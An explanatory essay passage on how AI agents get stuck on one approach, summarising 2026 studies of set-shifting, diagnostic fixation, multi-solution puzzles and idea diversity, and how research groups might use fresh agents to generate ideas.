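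A precise rule for when to switch approaches can also help. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested AI agents with tools that had worked but then became unreliable without warning. Telling agents to reuse whatever had worked most recently, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 out of 1, but a smaller model's only from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5's starting score was low partly because it called several tools at once, so the score overstates how rigid it was. The rule also depends on the agent being able to see that something failed, and failures in alignment research are often hard to see.

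Larger models aren't necessarily more flexible. *MedEinst* (2026) gave models medical cases that resembled a familiar diagnosis but contained evidence for another, and found no meaningful link between a model's size and how often the resemblance misled it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, was misled 60.9% of the time. Newer models may do better.

*Beyond One Path* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether agents can change their approach. Its puzzles had several solutions that worked in different ways, and once an agent had used one, it had to find another. The best model found 53.6% of the solutions, compared with 79.9% for people. When one approach stopped working, models tended to try another tool in the same way. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might respond to a failed SAE by training a different kind of SAE.

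Park's team improved all four models it tested by separating the search for ideas from the choice between them. The agent first listed what it could do with the available objects, without seeing the goal or its earlier failures, and then used that information to choose. Telling a model to be unconventional helps less. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that such prompts made ideas moderately more novel, but models still produced similar ones. Asking a model to answer as a physicist may not help, because a persona can cause its own fixation (*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, 2026).

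One advantage of AI agents over experienced colleagues is that a group can start a new agent with no memory of the group's work. The group could describe the problem to several different models without mentioning its usual method, collect their ideas and only then explain what it has already tried. The new agents would still know the published literature, so they might propose the field's favourite method anyway. Someone would also have to recognise a good idea. The agents in *Automating ML for Science* (2026) often couldn't tell which of their ideas were new, and one repeatedly presented a standard way of adjusting the learning rate as a creative breakthrough.
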